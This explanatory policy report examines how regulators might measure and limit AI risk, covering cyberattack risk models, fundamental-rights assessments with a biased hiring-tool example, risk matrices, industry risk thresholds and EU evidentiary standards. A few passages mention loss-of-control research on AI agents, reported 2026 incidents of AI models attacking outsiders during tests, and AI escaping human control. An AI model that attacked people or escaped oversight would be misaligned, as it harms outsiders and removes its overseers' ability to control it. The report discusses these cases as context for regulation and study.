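The other evidence is also hard to use. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but ChatGPT was released only about halfway through that period, and the count doesn't show how many attackers used AI. Security companies may also exaggerate the threats their products address. Someone would have to keep revising the network's structure as well as its figures.

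### Which decisions each approach can serve

Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, so the two approaches differ mainly in what they represent. Murray and colleagues follow one kind of attack from its first step to a financial loss, while Jackson and colleagues combine many influences on both attack and defence and end with a threshold.

Following a single attack is more useful for examining a provider's own assessment or comparing safeguards. In the ransomware example, a measure that halves the criminals' chance of locking the backups also halves the yearly loss, whatever the other six figures are. The regulator can therefore compare measures even if it doesn't trust the total, as long as it allows for attackers changing their methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give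 different totals but rank the safeguards in the same order, the ranking is more credible.

The broader network is better structured for general thresholds and long-term monitoring because it includes defences and can use many kinds of new evidence. A threshold also needs to err on the side of caution, but the nine scenarios cover only some cyberattacks, so their combined estimate is closer to a minimum than a total. Regulators could use that estimate to justify examining an AI model more closely, but not to conclude that the model is safe.

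To decide whether a risk counts as systemic under EU law, the AI Office has to compare a model with less advanced AI models. Murray and colleagues' baseline is a world without AI, so the AI Office would need to run the calculation again for the best freely available model. If criminals succeed 4.1% of the time with a frontier model and 3.5% with a freely available one, only 0.6 percentage points depend on the frontier model, a difference small enough that the errors described above could account for it.

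Neither approach could yet support an order to withdraw an AI model, because one has figures that its own developers consider unfit for decisions and the other has no figures. A regulator could still use a scenario to decide what evidence to collect for such an order, starting with the step in the scenario whose uncertainty affects the result most.

### Beyond cyberattacks

Risk models for other kinds of harm are much less developed. In a post from late 2025, Jan and Charbel reported finding fewer than ten papers that modelled catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. They also cited a survey in which estimates from experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) differed by a factor of about a hundred.

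**Biological attacks.** *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains how to apply the six-step method to biological attacks. The multiplication stays the same, but no database of attacks exists to supply a baseline, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. Few people understand laboratory work, biological weapons and biodefence, so the panel needs experts in each. Murray and colleagues also describe estimates that start from a hypothetical study result. In one, experts estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A regulator could use such an estimate to decide in advance how to respond if a study found that result.

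**Manipulation.** Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. Jan and Charbel list large-scale political manipulation among the threats that still lacked a rigorous risk model. The phishing network ends at the deception of one employee. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how severe the harm could be over five years in 24 areas, including misinformation. The answers can help a regulator decide which areas to examine first. But the experts estimated the severity of harm directly, without modeling the steps that lead to it, so a regulator can't use their answers to estimate how a better test score or a new safeguard would change the risk.

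**Loss of control.** A world without AI can't serve as the baseline for this risk, because the risk wouldn't exist there. Carlucci and colleagues analysed how an AI company could lose control of its agents. With help from an AI model, they produced about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into about 30, without assigning likelihoods. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compares a loss-of-control score for 13 AI models with how often each one failed in simulated scenarios, using 20 versions of every scenario.

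This relates the results of one kind of test to those of another, but not to harm. Estimating harm would also require knowing how much access companies give their AI agents, how quickly staff notice a problem and whether they can still stop it. Providers can measure some of this on their own systems. For now, a regulator would learn more from those measurements and the failure rates in simulations than from an estimate of yearly losses.

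## Can harms to fundamental rights be assessed with the same methods?

The ransomware calculation gives losses in euros, so an analyst can add one company's loss to another's. Many regulators also have to protect people from discrimination, intrusions on privacy and unfair procedures, and these harms have no common unit. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights cannot be expressed in money. Yet the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and it applies that definition to harms to rights as well as to injuries.

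### The objection to multiplying

Multiplying probability by severity makes harms interchangeable, and a big enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh any of them. Many lawyers reject this for fundamental rights, which they see as moral boundaries that protect a person's dignity. On this view, an employer can't excuse rejecting a woman for her religion by showing that the practice saves a thousand other applicants some time.

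Malgieri and Santos (2025) point out in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* that, in practice, assessors who look for measurable harm find it mainly where money or health is at stake. If someone secretly reads a stranger's diary, the victim may lose no money and suffer no illness, so a count of damages would miss the intrusion.

But Malgieri and Santos don't rule out measurement. Although a court either finds a violation or doesn't, interference with a right comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there interferes more, and filming them through their living-room window interferes even more. The EU's Court of Justice reasons this way too. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of phone and internet data, it held that judges must measure how serious an interference is and check that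 the public interest behind it is important enough.

Malgieri and Santos grade an interference with a fundamental right by how the law treats it, how the people affected and society perceive it, and how it changes people's lives. The assessor rates each factor low, medium or high, then judges the case as a whole instead of adding up scores. Two careful assessors could still disagree, which makes it harder for a regulator to treat companies alike, as it must.

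Other legal scholars still use probability, but they define a risk to a right as uncertainty about whether a practice would violate it. They want stricter safeguards in borderline cases. Malgieri and Santos object that this approach offers few concrete criteria for new technologies, since someone still has to decide which violations are clear enough to serve as comparisons.

### Putting severity first

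Gasiola and colleagues reply that harms to rights can be assessed with numbers, provided that multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't decide the outcome alone. They read the AI Act as balancing interests in two steps. The first weighs the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose. For example, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The second weighs how much a rule would reduce the remaining risk against the burden it would put on companies and authorities. The result may be a ban, a set of requirements or no rule at all.

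In this framework, the assessor assesses severity first and estimates probability only for harms above a severity threshold. The scale can be rough, because the assessor only needs to judge whether one interference is worse than another, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. Gasiola and colleagues hold that no purpose can outweigh the harm if a system interferes with the core of a right.

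The EU AI Act's list of bans is evidence against assessing harms to fundamental rights only by multiplying severity by likelihood. With some exceptions, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, and the ban doesn't depend on how likely harm is in a given case. Multiplication alone could not explain such a rule, because it would rate a very severe but very unlikely harm as mild.

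The approach works less well for small harms that accumulate. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly. An assessor who applied a severity threshold to each post separately would miss their combined effect. The assessor therefore has to decide first whether to assess the harm from a single post or from a year of posts.

Both camps grade severity without putting a price on it, and both leave the final decision to human judgement. Gasiola and colleagues weigh calculated risk alongside other considerations, whereas Malgieri and Santos start from the possible breach of a legal rule. A regulator can use either approach, but it needs facts about who is affected and how.

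### A hiring tool with a good average

Suppose 100,000 people a year apply for jobs through an AI tool that decides who gets an interview, and 10,000 of them are qualified. The tool wrongly rejects 500 of the qualified applicants, or 5%. The provider advertises this error rate as better than that of human recruiters, but the rate differs between ethnic groups.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
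|---|---|---|---|
| One ethnic minority | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 380 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

Minority applicants are six times as likely as others to be wrongly denied an interview. These errors hardly affect the overall error rate because the minority makes up only a twentieth of the qualified applicants. The overall rate can even fall while the minority's rate rises. If an update cut the error rate for everyone else to 2% and raised it to 40% for the minority, the overall rate would fall to 3.9%.

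An ordinary test on a random sample of 100 qualified applicants could miss the gap. The sample would contain about five members of the minority, and there is a 25% chance that the tool would wrongly reject none of them. Testers should deliberately include more minority applicants. With 200 qualified minority applicants, they could expect about 48 wrongful rejections, enough to show a clear difference.

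Testers also have to know who belongs to the minority, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal, lets providers and deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A company can therefore no longer simply say that the law forbids it to check for bias.

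The error rate also depends on who decided which applicants were "qualified". If the provider used past recruiters' decisions as the correct answers, and those recruiters undervalued foreign diplomas, the tool could repeat their bias and still show no errors. A regulator should ask for a sample of applications that independent recruiters have judged without seeing names or the earlier decisions.

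Even a well-measured gap between groups does not prove unlawful discrimination. EU law allows an employer to use a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The regulator would have to ask whether another tool could select good staff with a smaller gap. Fair procedure is often simpler to check, because an inspector doesn't need to estimate any probability to find out whether a rejected applicant can get a person to review the decision.

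### What a risk matrix does with the same figures

Many organisations summarise risks in a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Suppose a regulator's matrix rates a harm as low risk if it is minor and has a probability below 1%, high risk if it is serious and has a probability of at least 1%, and medium risk otherwise. The hiring tool can then be rated low, medium or high risk.

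| What counts as the harm | Probability | Severity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application ends in a wrongful rejection | 0.5% | Minor | Low |
| A qualified applicant loses an interview | 5% | Minor | Medium |
| A qualified minority applicant loses an interview because of bias | Up to 24% | Serious | High |

The numbers in every row are correct. The first row divides the 500 errors by all 100,000 applications, including those from unqualified people, whom the tool could not wrongly reject. The second counts only qualified applicants. The third counts unequal treatment as a harm in its own right, more serious than a missed interview. Its figure is given as "up to" because some of those applicants would have been wrongly rejected even without the unequal treatment. If the assessor instead estimated the probability that at least one qualified applicant would lose an interview during the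 year, it would be close to 100%.

Matrices can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, even where the harm is purely financial. Louis Anthony Cox, the critic of the terrorism formula, showed this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). If any loss above €10,000 counts as serious in the same matrix, a 9% chance of losing €11,000 is high risk, while a 0.9% chance of losing €900,000 is only medium. The expected loss is €990 in the first case and €8,100 in the second. Someone who put severity first would also start with the second, so both schools would reject the matrix's order here.

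Some tools keep the matrix but avoid merging rights into one score. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes FRIAct, which combines a questionnaire with a severity-and-probability matrix and produces a separate score for each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A good score for data protection therefore can't offset a poor one for non-discrimination. The scores still depend on how the assessor defines each harm, so a regulator should ask for those definitions too.

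### The assessments that organisations already have to make

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III. According to RGPD's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A town hall that used the hiring tool would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain using it generally would not.

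The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also explains how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but doesn't need approval.

Nothing in this list expressly requires an error rate for each group. The town hall could write "possible bias against ethnic minorities" and never discover the 24%. The AI Office has to develop a questionnaire template for these assessments, and could use it to ask for such figures or the reason they are missing. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) wants meaningful public consultation on the template. People who have dealt with automated rejections may well know of problems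 that neither the deployer nor the AI Office would think to ask about.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes the analysis in more detail in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The assessor first examines the system's context, including whether AI is a suitable solution. The assessor then consults the people affected, assesses the risks, plans how to reduce them, and repeats the review as circumstances change. The early results determine how much work the later steps need, so a simple tool doesn't require the full procedure.

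HUDERIA splits severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects, for how long, and how vulnerable they are) and reversibility, and treats probability as a separate variable. Because scope includes vulnerability and protected characteristics, the harm to the 500 minority applicants gets more weight than it would in a simple head count. Because severity also depends on reversibility, faster human reviews would make the harm less severe even if the tool made just as many errors. An applicant who gets a review within a week may still be interviewed, but one who gets it after a year has lost the job.

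HUDERIA isn't binding, and organisations may use only parts of it. A provider's statement that it "followed HUDERIA" therefore means little until the regulator knows which parts the provider used and whom it consulted.

Large companies have published rights assessments under the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year. The term here refers to the effects of large online services, not of advanced AI models. These risks include negative effects on the exercise of fundamental rights. Before the first reports came out, Access Now's *Towards Meaningful Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the DSA* (2023) proposed minimum requirements to keep the assessments from becoming a "tick box" exercise.

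The companies published their first reports in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in 2025 and found that the reports focused on harmful posts by users and paid too little attention to the platforms' design, such as the systems that decide which posts people see. The reports also contained little data on whether safeguards worked and little evidence that the companies had consulted the people affected. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but readers can verify the finding about missing data by checking the reports.

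The European Commission found a similar weakness in the shopping platform Temu's risk assessment. In July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that the assessment was inaccurate and relied on general industry information instead of details of Temu's own marketplace. Evidence from test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products. That case concerned product safety, but a regulator could test the hiring tool in the same way, by submitting pairs of equivalent CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnic origin.

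### Risk hacking and how to limit it

The three rows for the hiring tool also show how easy risk hacking is. A provider that wants the lowest class can simply choose the first row and support it with accurate data. It can also choose which groups to compare. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Among qualified applicants, the tool passes 76% of the minority and 96% of everyone else, a ratio of 79%, just under the 80% threshold. If the provider pools the minority with another group of 500 people who pass at 96%, the combined rate is 86% and the ratio rises to 90%.

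Gasiola and colleagues point out that if an assessor estimates probability only from observed cases, any unrecorded harm gets a probability of zero. A provider can therefore gain from testing less. If it tested its system on only five minority applicants and found no wrongful rejections, it could report no risk to them.

A regulator can remove much of this freedom by fixing the measure before the provider collects results. For hiring tools, it could define the harm as the wrongful rejection of a qualified applicant, set the period at one year and name the groups whose results providers must report separately. It could also require providers to use the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate instead of the observed rate. If a test finds no errors, the upper limit of a standard 95% estimate is about 45% with five applicants and about 1.5% with 200. A provider with a good tool would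 then benefit from more testing, which could only reveal problems when the observed rate was used.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for probability estimates under several definitions, because no single definition suits every case. In the hiring example, a provider would have to submit all three rows, and the regulator would see that the class depended on the definition. The regulator should decide in advance which result determines the class, or the argument over definitions will start again when the class has to be chosen.

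Publishing the results of assessments also helps, and Irigoyen and colleagues note that it creates public pressure. Canada's questionnaire for federal automated decisions uses the same questions and scoring for every project, so outsiders can compare the published results of two similar projects and ask why one received a lower level, which they couldn't do if each organisation designed its own scale.

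Fixed measures have two drawbacks. Small companies may struggle to find enough test cases for every group, and providers can tune a tool to the official measure. If the regulator checks only ethnic groups, a provider may close the gap in error rates between them and leave a large one for older women. The regulator can make this harder by keeping some of its test CVs secret and by requiring providers to store individual results, so that it can later calculate error rates for groups not named at the start.

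## What level of risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Once a regulator has chosen how to measure a harm, someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Providers of the most capable AI models currently decide this themselves. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have decided it publicly for decades, usually by combining a fixed limit with a duty to keep reducing risk below it.

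### Three bands of risk in Britain

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A broadly acceptable risk is like the risks people ignore in daily life. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and people accept them for the sake of a benefit, provided the company keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

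HSE sets the upper limit for a tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable.

HSE treats these figures as guidelines, and most industries stay well below the upper limits. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. A low figure doesn't always make a risk acceptable. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which placed an unfair burden on their tenants. The average hid this, as it did with the hiring tool.

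The bands combine three approaches that HSE considers inadequate on their own. A fixed limit protects everyone but can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Requiring state-of-the-art safety measures ignores cost and could force a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

### How much a company has to spend

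Under ALARP, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine and is meant to favour safety. HSE has no formula for it, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. They expected companies to spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers, and to protect the public, up to twice the benefit when the risk was low and ten times when it was high.

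HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using standard values for deaths and injuries (about £1.3 million per death in 2003), removing the risk is worth £9,283. Multiplying that by a factor of ten means the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

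The result depends directly on the estimated probability. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the company would have to spend up to £9.3 million. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ by a factor of a hundred, so this calculation can't yet show how much a provider should spend to prevent a catastrophe. It could work for frequent harms such as ransomware. HSE doesn't let companies use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice.

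The test has no firm definition. Nail (2025) reports that in 2011 the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". An EU regulator could not simply adopt the test, because the AI Act is worded differently. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. British law is more lenient. HSE quotes a judgment that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible".

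### Targets for reactors, aircraft and disasters

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person living nearby already faces. Engineers can't measure this directly, so they also use limits on damage to the reactor. Behrens and Özcan compare these limits across countries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The US limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 years would meet the US limit but not the French one.

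*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys limits on acceptable risk in several industries. It notes that US nuclear regulators use their safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements, rather than to decide each case.

| Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public from an industrial activity (UK) | 1 in 10,000 per year |
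| Accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people (UK) | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Reactor core damage (US) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large release of radioactive material (US) | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |

The limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is one point on an FN curve, which shows how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people are allowed to happen. On one common curve, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so one with 500 or more deaths would be tolerable once in 50,000 years. The Netherlands has used a steeper curve, on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. This curve treats one disaster with 500 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each.

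Regulators differ widely on how rare a disaster must be for the risk to be acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, partly because the limits covered different activities. An AI regulator therefore can't copy a single accepted figure from other industries.

### The limits that AI providers set for themselves

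Under Commitment 4 of the EU's Code of Practice, providers write and justify their own risk acceptance criteria. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the criteria must include measurable tiers, with at least one that the provider's AI model has not reached. Providers must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities, models may improve after the assessment and users may get around safeguards. A provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, individually and together. Otherwise, it must restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess it again.

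The Code doesn't set the level of risk at which a provider has to stop. California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm, but no limit on how likely that harm may be.

In practice, providers mostly use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that some providers treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop development or release, while others use it to trigger stronger safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin. Providers also measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models.

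When the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk compound. Suppose each new AI model causes 5% more successful attacks than the previous one, and every provider accepts an increase of that size. After ten releases, successful attacks will have risen by 63%. A regulator can prevent this by making every provider use the same fixed baseline.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

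Koessler and colleagues propose deciding first how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold could be, for example, that an AI model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A risk model then shows which capabilities would push the risk above that limit.

In the earlier ransomware example, 2% of 1,000 yearly attempts succeed, and each success costs €1 million. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add no more than €10 million to yearly losses. Experts estimate that a model able to solve medium-difficulty test tasks would raise the success rate to 2.6%, adding €6 million, and that one able to solve hard tasks would raise it to 3.2%, adding €12 million. The capability threshold therefore belongs at the hard tasks. A provider could still release a model that solves them if safeguards kept half of the criminals from getting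 its help, since the added loss would then be €6 million.

If the number of attempts later doubled, even the medium-level model would add €12 million. The capability threshold would then be too lenient, even though the AI model had not changed. A provider that set the threshold without a risk estimate would have no way to notice this.

Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unintentionally accept far more risk in one area than in the other. Fixing the risk limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide after seeing the results that they are good enough. The company can still choose the cheapest safeguard that keeps risk below the limit.

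The main objection to numerical risk limits is false precision. An estimate of 0.8% appears to meet a limit of 1%, but the evidence may be equally consistent with 0.1% or 8%. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to manipulate the overall estimate. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are still unreliable, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which companies can test for.

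*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers a larger role where the data allow it. For cyberattacks, it favours tiers based on the probability and size of the harm. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For risks without usable numbers, it would base the tiers on how much of a harmful scenario has already happened, and on capabilities alone only as a last resort. Dividing risks this way makes sense for a regulator, but even the cyber estimates aren't yet good enough to decide a case near the limit.

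### When a prohibition works better

A prohibition avoids the need to estimate probability. HSE accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". A prohibition also treats all companies alike and leaves them little room to justify a risk with clever calculations. The AI Act already prohibits certain practices, such as inferring workers' emotions.

A prohibition removes the benefits along with the harm. A ban on AI models that can find software flaws would also take them away from the people who repair those flaws. Prohibitions are easier to justify when the banned practice has little legitimate use or is a dangerous procedure, such as testing cyberattacks in an unsealed environment.

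Banning an outcome is less straightforward, because the regulator may still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a law prohibited AI models that could escape human control, the regulator would have to determine whether a particular model could do so. Unless the model had already escaped, the regulator would need a test and a judgement about how much doubt to accept.

### When every provider stays under its limit

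Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies. Suppose each provider may add up to 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that causes €1 billion in damage. If ten providers are at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is 9.6% a year. If the limit applies to each model instead and every provider has four, the chance is 33%.

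A provider can also get around a limit on single scenarios, for example by dividing ransomware into attacks on hospitals, schools and town halls and keeping each below the limit. The US once had separate limits for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch, each set at 30 in a million. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, so splitting a risk between categories no longer helps.

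The total is harder to divide when AI models are interchangeable. Suppose ten providers offer equally useful models, which together raise successful ransomware attacks from 20 to 41 a year. If one provider withdrew its model, criminals would use another, and there would still be 41 attacks. Each provider could truthfully report that its model adds no attacks, although the ten together cause 21. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

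Aviation regulators derived the limit for each possible system failure from a limit for the whole aircraft. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators set a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures combined. They assumed, for convenience, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a probability of 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

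An AI regulator could also set a limit on total risk, but dividing it among companies would be contentious. Equal shares would allow a small newcomer as much risk as the largest company, while shares based on users would protect companies that are already large. Neither method would cover open models that criminals run on their own computers. The AI Act sets no such limit, and the Code's request that providers judge their risks together covers only the risks of their own model.

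The AI Office could still estimate the total, since it can request information from every provider. If the total were too high, requiring stronger safeguards from all providers at once would work better than restricting one, and would treat them equally.

### Who should choose the limit

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries. In all four, public agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet it. AI companies mostly do both themselves. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, because the public bears the harm and companies have an interest in lenient limits.

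A regulator also needs political backing for such a choice. HSE based its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on their risks, and ministers judged the risk that remained after safety improvements to be just tolerable. The limit therefore came from a public decision that local people could dispute, because it concerned a real place.

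Political control can also loosen limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, not individual regulators, must define tolerable risk, because regulators had become too cautious. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) agreed that practice had drifted toward caution, noting that regulators were aiming to keep the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. It promised a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" and an expert panel to clarify the bands by June. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some of the clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

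The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping the 50-year-old rule that companies must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) links the proposal to the Trump administration's wish to power AI data centres with nuclear energy. One radiation physicist supports the change because nobody could agree on what was "reasonable". A public body can loosen a safety rule, but it has to publish the proposal and people can object before it takes effect, whereas a company can change its own threshold without asking anyone.

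In the EU, legislators would probably have to set any binding limit on AI risk, and they have so far left "acceptable" undefined. After a public consultation, the AI Office could start by setting a provisional, non-binding limit on the risk from cyberattacks. Providers that follow the Code already have to send the Office their full safety frameworks and explain how government input affects their decisions. The Office could therefore ask each provider whether its capability thresholds would keep risk below the provisional limit and, if not, why it considers a higher risk acceptable.

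## How strong must the evidence be before a regulator can act?

A limit on risk achieves little if the regulator can't defend its finding that a company has exceeded it. Companies can challenge most binding decisions in court, where judges usually check whether the regulator reached its finding properly, on the evidence it had at the time, rather than redo the risk assessment. A regulator can rarely repair a weak record afterwards, so it has to plan the assessment from the start with the expectation that a court may read it.

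### What EU courts check

EU judges give the Commission leeway in technical matters. Mougan and colleagues trace this leeway to *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90), a 1991 judgment that also attached conditions to it. A university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European company made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts and decided that a European company did make one.

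The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid. It held that an authority with this much discretion must examine a case "carefully and impartially", hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. Nothing showed that the experts knew the sciences in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did. The university had no chance to explain its needs to them, and the decision barely explained why the European microscope was equivalent. The AI Office would make the same mistake about expertise if it let software engineers alone decide whether an AI model helps people make a virus.

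*Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) concerned the Commission's decision to block a merger between the owner of Tetra Pak, which dominated drinks cartons, and Sidel, a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that the merged company would use its power in cartons to push rivals out of the market for bottle machines. The EU courts overturned the decision. The Court of Justice said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it supports the conclusion. It said the quality of the evidence is especially important where chains of cause and effect are "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish".

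That is a fair description of most AI risk models. In the hospital example, a case file with only the Zero Energy result might be accurate and reliable but would be incomplete, because that test covers only one of the steps that lead to the harm.

The courts also held that the Commission was wrong to refuse to consider Tetra Laval's promises about its future conduct. So if a provider offers stricter safeguards during a case, the AI Office should assess them, even if it doubts they will work.

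### Acting before the science is settled

The precautionary principle allows a public body to take protective measures while scientists are unsure how large a risk is, or whether it exists. It became important in EU law through environmental, health and safety rules. Gasiola and colleagues note that the principle justifies preventive measures based on a risk assessment, so a regulator that invokes it still needs evidence.

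*Pfizer* (T-13/99, 2002) shows how strong the evidence must be before a regulator can act. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, sued.

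The court upheld the ban. It held that an authority can act without conclusive proof of a risk, but not on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data must adequately support the existence of the risk. An authority can also depart from its scientific advisers' opinion if its reasons are of a comparable scientific standard. The EU institutions met this condition partly by relying on findings in the committee's own report.

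Before the incidents of 2026, a provider might have dismissed the danger of AI models attacking outsiders during tests as conjecture. Regulators can now point to several disclosed cases and to experiments that help explain them. This evidence is good support for requiring companies to seal their test environments, but much weaker support for withdrawing an AI model because it might one day escape human control and cause a catastrophe. That claim depends on many further steps for which there are no data.

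In a 2000 communication, the Commission explained how it would use the precautionary principle. It said that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. It also said that the authority should compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, review the measure as new data arrive, and decide who has to produce the missing evidence.

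The communication also discusses who bears the burden of proof. Companies that need approval before they can sell a product, such as a medicine, have to show that it is safe. General-purpose AI models need no such approval in the EU, so the burden will usually fall on the AI Office. The communication lets authorities shift it to the producer in individual cases, but not as a general rule.

Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that precaution can justify either acting or not acting, because both create risks. Withdrawing an AI model that finds software flaws, for example, would hinder defenders as well as criminals. The communication's comparison of benefits and costs partly answers this objection, if the regulator counts the effects on both groups. Precaution is also easier to defend when it leads to more investigation. Mougan and colleagues argue that precaution weighs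 considerably in favour of continuing model evaluations until the regulator has adequate confidence in the risk estimate.

### Significant risk and reasoned decisions in the United States

The US Supreme Court required stronger evidence for limits on workplace chemicals in a 1980 case usually called *Benzene*. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit industry could achieve. Most of its evidence came from workers exposed to much higher levels.

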